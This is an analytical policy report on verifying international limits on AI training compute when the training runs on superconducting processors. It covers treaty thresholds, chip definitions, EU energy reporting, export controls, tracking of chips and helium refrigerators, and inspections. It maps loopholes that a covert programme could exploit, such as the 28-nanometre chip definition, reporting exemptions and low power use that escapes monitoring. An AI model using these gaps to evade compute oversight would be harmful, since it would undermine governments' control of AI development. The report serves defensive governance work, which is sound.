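Baker draws cautiously optimistic lessons for AI. He considers rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, verified through mechanisms built into the chips. He then compares the likely obstacles with those that nuclear treaties overcame. States would have to reveal the locations of data centres, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers disclosed their weapons bases. By his rough calculation, inspections would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. He expects states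 to be less willing to pay, because they give AI security a lower priority.

His optimism depends on developers having affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and on governments starting a limited verification system early. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections, for example, covered only research reactors before they extended to all of a country's nuclear facilities. Superconducting processors would need separate preparation, since a mechanism designed for a silicon chip would probably not work at 4 kelvin. Inspectors could develop and test a suitable one on the first prototypes, long before such machines reached a compute threshold. US analysts could not prepare this way for the Soviet centrifuges, because thousands were already running before the US knew that the plant existed.

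## Chip tracking, purchases and legal definitions that do not depend on power

Most proposed limits on AI are defined by the amount of computation used, not electricity, so they would apply to a superconducting machine however little power it drew. To enforce them, verifiers would have to track the chips, the refrigerators and the people who build both.

### Limits counted in operations

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposed agreements: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. All four prohibit training runs above a total number of operations. A machine reaches such a limit after:

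time = limit / (peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a machine's peak speed that it achieves in practice. At 40 percent utilisation, imec's projected 20-exaFLOPS stack would perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licence required above | Time for one stack | Prohibited above | Time for one stack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft treaty (*An International Agreement*) | 10²² operations | 21 minutes | 10²⁴ operations | 35 hours |
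| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none listed | | 10²⁵ operations | 14 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ operations | 14 days | 10²⁷ operations | 4 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ operations | 14 days | 10²⁷ operations | 4 years |

One stack could exceed the strictest limit in a day and a half, using about 17 megawatt-hours of electricity. H100s of equal capacity would use about 700 megawatt-hours in the same time. A single stack would need about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁷ operations, but twenty stacks would reach it in about ten weeks. Together they would draw 10 megawatts, roughly as much as the smallest site that open satellite methods find reliably.

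One stack would also run at twice the per-site limit on computing speed that *A Narrow Path* proposes, and five stacks would just reach the limit in *Keep the Future Human*.

These times may be underestimates, because the stack's slow link to main memory could leave its processors idle much of the time. At 10 percent utilisation, one stack would need six days to reach 10²⁴ operations.

Some enacted rules also count operations, including two described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports on computing clusters that had fast networks and could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second. Both relied on companies to report their own figures, and Ansari finds that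 none of the EU, the United States and Britain has an independent technical way to check them.

More efficient hardware does not change the number of operations in a training run, but better algorithms reduce it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, algorithms would cut the required computation 40-fold in about three and a half years, the same factor as the stack's projected power saving over H100s. Algorithmic progress is therefore a more serious problem than superconducting hardware for a limit on operations.

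### What counts as an AI chip

The draft treaty defines a training run as any computation that adjusts an AI's parameters, whatever hardware performs it. Inspectors would count operations both as 16-bit equivalents and in the format the chip used, and take the higher total. This rule specifies how to account for numerical precision, which some other thresholds leave open.

The treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Six of the 6,400 processors in imec's stack would together exceed that computing capacity, and a single laboratory cooler could keep them cold.

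The treaty's definition of chips fits superconducting hardware less well. It treats AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", meaning integrated circuits made with a process at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre node. Node names describe generations of silicon transistors and have no agreed equivalent for Josephson junctions. imec plans features of about 28 nanometres, but its smallest junctions today are 150 nanometres across.

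An operator could therefore argue that a superconducting processor is not an advanced chip and so cannot be an AI chip. If that argument succeeded, the rules on tracking chip production might not apply. The treaty's commentary supports the opposite reading, because it calls for monitoring any chips that can train or run AI and exceed the capacity limit. Negotiators could remove the doubt if they defined AI chips by computing capacity alone. The ban on large training runs would apply whether or not the argument succeeded.

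### Rules stated in kilowatts

Rules that use electricity as a stand-in for computing are much easier to satisfy with efficient hardware. Scher and Thiergart consider requiring declaration of every data centre above, for example, 5 megawatts, but argue that tracking chips would work better. Ten of imec's stacks would together have the capacity of 200,000 H100s and draw 5 megawatts.

The EU already has a power threshold for data centres, although it serves energy policy and not AI control. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report each year on data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed information technology (IT) power, defined as the combined nominal demand of the network, server and storage equipment in the computer room. A few hundred H100s are enough to reach that threshold.

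The refrigerator would not count towards the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold. imec's stack would draw that much in total, but its cold electronics would use only about 1 kilowatt. It would therefore take about 500 stacks, with refrigerators drawing 250 megawatts, to reach the threshold. A regulator might argue that the refrigerator is part of the server, as a fan is in an ordinary one, but the definition does not say so, and the compressors would normally be outside the computer room.

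Room-temperature servers, storage and network equipment do count. If a stack needed a megawatt of this equipment, the site would have to report its total energy use, which includes cooling and so would include the refrigerator.

That figure might not look unusual. Total energy would be about 1.5 times IT energy, or slightly more with cooling for the ordinary equipment. A draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) gives the current European average as 1.6. A stack with hardly any other equipment would have a ratio in the hundreds, which any official would notice, but such a site would be exempt from reporting.

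The reporting scheme has other limits for verifiers. The Commission and national governments see the figures for individual sites, but the public sees only totals. *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre industry association EUDCA, says that sites used exclusively for defence and civil protection are exempt. The Commission's draft of March 2026 would let smaller data centres report and obtain an energy label, but operators who preferred to stay unknown could choose not to report. The Commission published a revised draft on 2 July 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*.

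### US export controls

In 2025, entry 3A001.d of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US list of controlled goods, covered digital circuits with superconducting gates if a gate's delay multiplied by its power was below 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The SFQ gate in JASON's 2012 study uses 0.4 attojoules, 1/25,000 of that limit. Practically all SFQ and AQFP logic therefore falls under the entry, including small laboratory chips. The low energy use that weakens satellite and grid monitoring is one of the entry's conditions for control.

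Entry 3A090 covers AI chips and, as Ansari notes, uses performance thresholds. The main one in 2025 was a total processing performance of 4,800. This score is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 15,824, and imec's projected processor would score about 49,000 regardless of its power consumption. The entry refers to digital processors, so it might not cover an analogue chip such as Great Sky's.

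The entries on cooling equipment cover small coolers better than industrial plants. In 2025, entry 3A904 included pulse-tube coolers that remove at least 1.5 watts at 4.2 kelvin, a common laboratory size, but not the kind of helium plant that a full stack would need. Entry 1B231 covered helium refrigeration units that remove more than 150 watts at 23 kelvin or below, but it listed them as equipment for plants that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so it might not cover a refrigerator sold for a computer.

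Export controls can give a verifier records of who bought what, but only for goods that cross a border. Ansari adds that controls on AI chips do not themselves provide a way to check where a chip goes after sale or what it is used for.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart give reasons for tracking chips rather than searching for hidden data centres. Developers might spread a training run over many sites too small to find. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and many existing data centres have that much power to spare.

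Scher and Thiergart also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement regulates. More than 80 percent of data-centre power goes to work other than AI, and some sites run classified government networks that states would not want foreigners to inspect. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the world's AI chips, so inspectors could monitor every factory. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data-centre construction as a second check.

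If computers used less power, hidden sites would be harder to find, which would strengthen the case for tracking chips as long as few companies could make the chips. This condition holds for silicon. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

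imec's design would avoid several of these bottlenecks. Older lithography machines can print 28-nanometre features, and the main memory is ordinary DRAM. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen plants worldwide for chips below 14 nanometres, but many more can work at 28. The process could therefore interest a country that cannot buy EUV machines. Inspectors would also lose one way of recognising AI chips, because the draft treaty's commentary expects them to look for large amounts of high-bandwidth memory.

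A factory would not need a large output to supply one machine. If all 120,000 chips in Holmes's estimate were as large as imec's processor and every one worked, they would fit on about 280 standard 300-millimetre wafers. If only one in ten worked, the factory would need about 2,800 wafers, which a pilot line could still produce. A verifier would therefore have to monitor research lines as well as mass production.

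Few organisations can make superconducting logic, which helps verifiers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, imec, and research institutes in Japan and China have production lines. Although imec's process suits the tools in a silicon factory, such a factory could not switch over quickly because it would have to learn to make Josephson junctions and many layers of superconducting wiring. Koopmanschap and Barten expect any covert chip factory to be easier to find than the computer it supplies, and the difference should be especially large for a computer the size of a shoebox.

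No superconducting processor yet has computing power comparable to that of leading AI chips, so verifiers could also keep a complete register by starting with the first one that does. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

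Memory purchases would be a weaker lead. Imec's stack holds 200 terabytes of DRAM, as much as a few hundred large servers, so the order would look ordinary. If the designers replaced the stack's slow memory link with high-bandwidth memory, a verifier could trace the order to the three companies that make it. Adding more cold memory would require many more superconducting chips.

Barnett thinks a new way of making AI chips without today's enormous factories is unlikely in the near term, because chip manufacturing is already one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed and new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. The history of Josephson-junction computing supports the second reason, since IBM began work on it in the 1960s and the largest circuits still have only about a million junctions. The first reason is less reassuring for Josephson junctions,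 because imec wants to reuse the tools of existing factories. Barnett also classes the loss of control over new chip production as difficult to reverse.

### Refrigerators and helium

Few companies make helium plants large enough for imec's stack. Two of them, Linde and the French company Air Liquide, built the LHC's main refrigerators. A verifier could ask the makers for customer lists and then ask each customer what its plant cools.

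Most helium plants have nothing to do with computing, so buying one would be a stronger lead if the same buyer also ordered superconducting chips. Tracking purchases, as with centrifuge parts, works only while countries have to buy from abroad, and Chinese manufacturers already build helium refrigerators of about the necessary size.

Customs records might help. Ansari cites research that used trade data under two international product codes, 8542 and 8419, to follow semiconductor goods and detect evasion of export controls. Code 8419 also includes machines for liquefying gases, but it covers so many other kinds of heating and cooling equipment that an analyst would need detailed records to identify a helium plant.

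Helium purchases would reveal less than the sale of the refrigerator. The plant reuses its helium, so the operator would mainly buy the first filling and replace what leaks. A first filling of a few thousand litres of liquid would weigh several hundred kilograms, about as much helium as several older hospital MRI scanners contain.

The site could not replace the refrigerator with purchased liquid helium, because the stack would boil off more than 4 tonnes a day, roughly the entire helium stock of SLAC's accelerator. Any stack that ran for long would therefore need its own refrigerator, and a supplier would have a record of the order.

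### New hardware in the draft treaty

Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts research that would advance the manufacture of AI-relevant chips, as well as the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. According to the commentary, a data centre with more efficient chips would be easier to conceal because it would use less electricity, and the restrictions are also meant to prevent new manufacturing methods that would let chips escape tracking.

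Under these rules, an international technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research. They would have to stop prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The restrictions would clearly cover imec's and Snowcap's AI projects.

Other superconducting research would be harder to classify. SFQ circuits can control quantum computers, and the treaty allows work on specific applications that does not advance general AI. But a process developed to make denser chips for quantum computers could also be used to make AI processors. The technical body would have to decide which research to allow, and could revise its decision as the technology developed.

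If delay would create a security risk, the treaty would allow the head of the technical body to immediately change the limits on training and cluster size, or the boundaries of restricted research, for 30 days. After that, the changes would need approval from an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. This emergency power does not cover the definition of an advanced chip, so closing the 28-nanometre gap would require the ordinary procedure.

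Article VI would halt AI chip production at any factory that inspectors could not track. If negotiators made clear that superconducting processors count as AI chips, the article would also cover pilot lines that make them.

The treaty also counts cooling equipment as AI hardware. If inspectors could not establish what a machine was doing, Article VII would require its owner to switch off the AI hardware and let them confirm that it stayed off. Confirming that would be unusually easy with a superconducting computer, because it cannot work above the critical temperature of its wiring. An inspector could use a thermometer to check that the cold vessel had warmed up.

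Hardware controls inside the chip would be harder to transfer to Josephson-junction computers. Ansari assesses 20 hardware-based controls, from power monitoring to remote off-switches, but does not systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware. Ansari does not mention superconducting logic.

The omission matters for one of the off-switch designs, which spreads up to 10,000 small security circuits of about 40,000 transistors each across a chip. These circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but if each transistor became one junction, they would use about 400 million junctions, two thirds of the number on imec's projected processor. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. That might suit a superconducting machine better, because the guard could be an ordinary silicon chip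 at room temperature. Engineers have not established how much such a guard would slow a machine down.

### Informants and staff interviews

People who work on a hidden machine could report it no matter how little power it used. Article X of the draft treaty would protect employees, contractors and suppliers who reported concealed chips or undeclared data centres. It would offer them and their families asylum and cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented them from reporting. For a superconducting site, potential informants would include the computer's designers, the engineers who installed the refrigerator and the operators who kept it running.

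Article IX adds interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. The treaty's commentary estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that the main chip-industry companies have about a million employees. There are probably far fewer specialists in superconducting logic. Barnett argues that a government would find it hard to recruit AI researchers for a secret programme unnoticed because there are so few of them. An unexplained move by several superconducting-circuit designers could likewise be a warning sign of a secret programme.

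A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. A shoebox-sized computer might be easy to move before the inspectors arrived, but the helium plant would still be there.

The treaty allows only 20 such inspections per country each year, so inspectors could not visit several hundred helium plants and would need purchase records or informants to choose among them. Each inspection would also need the Executive Council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory.
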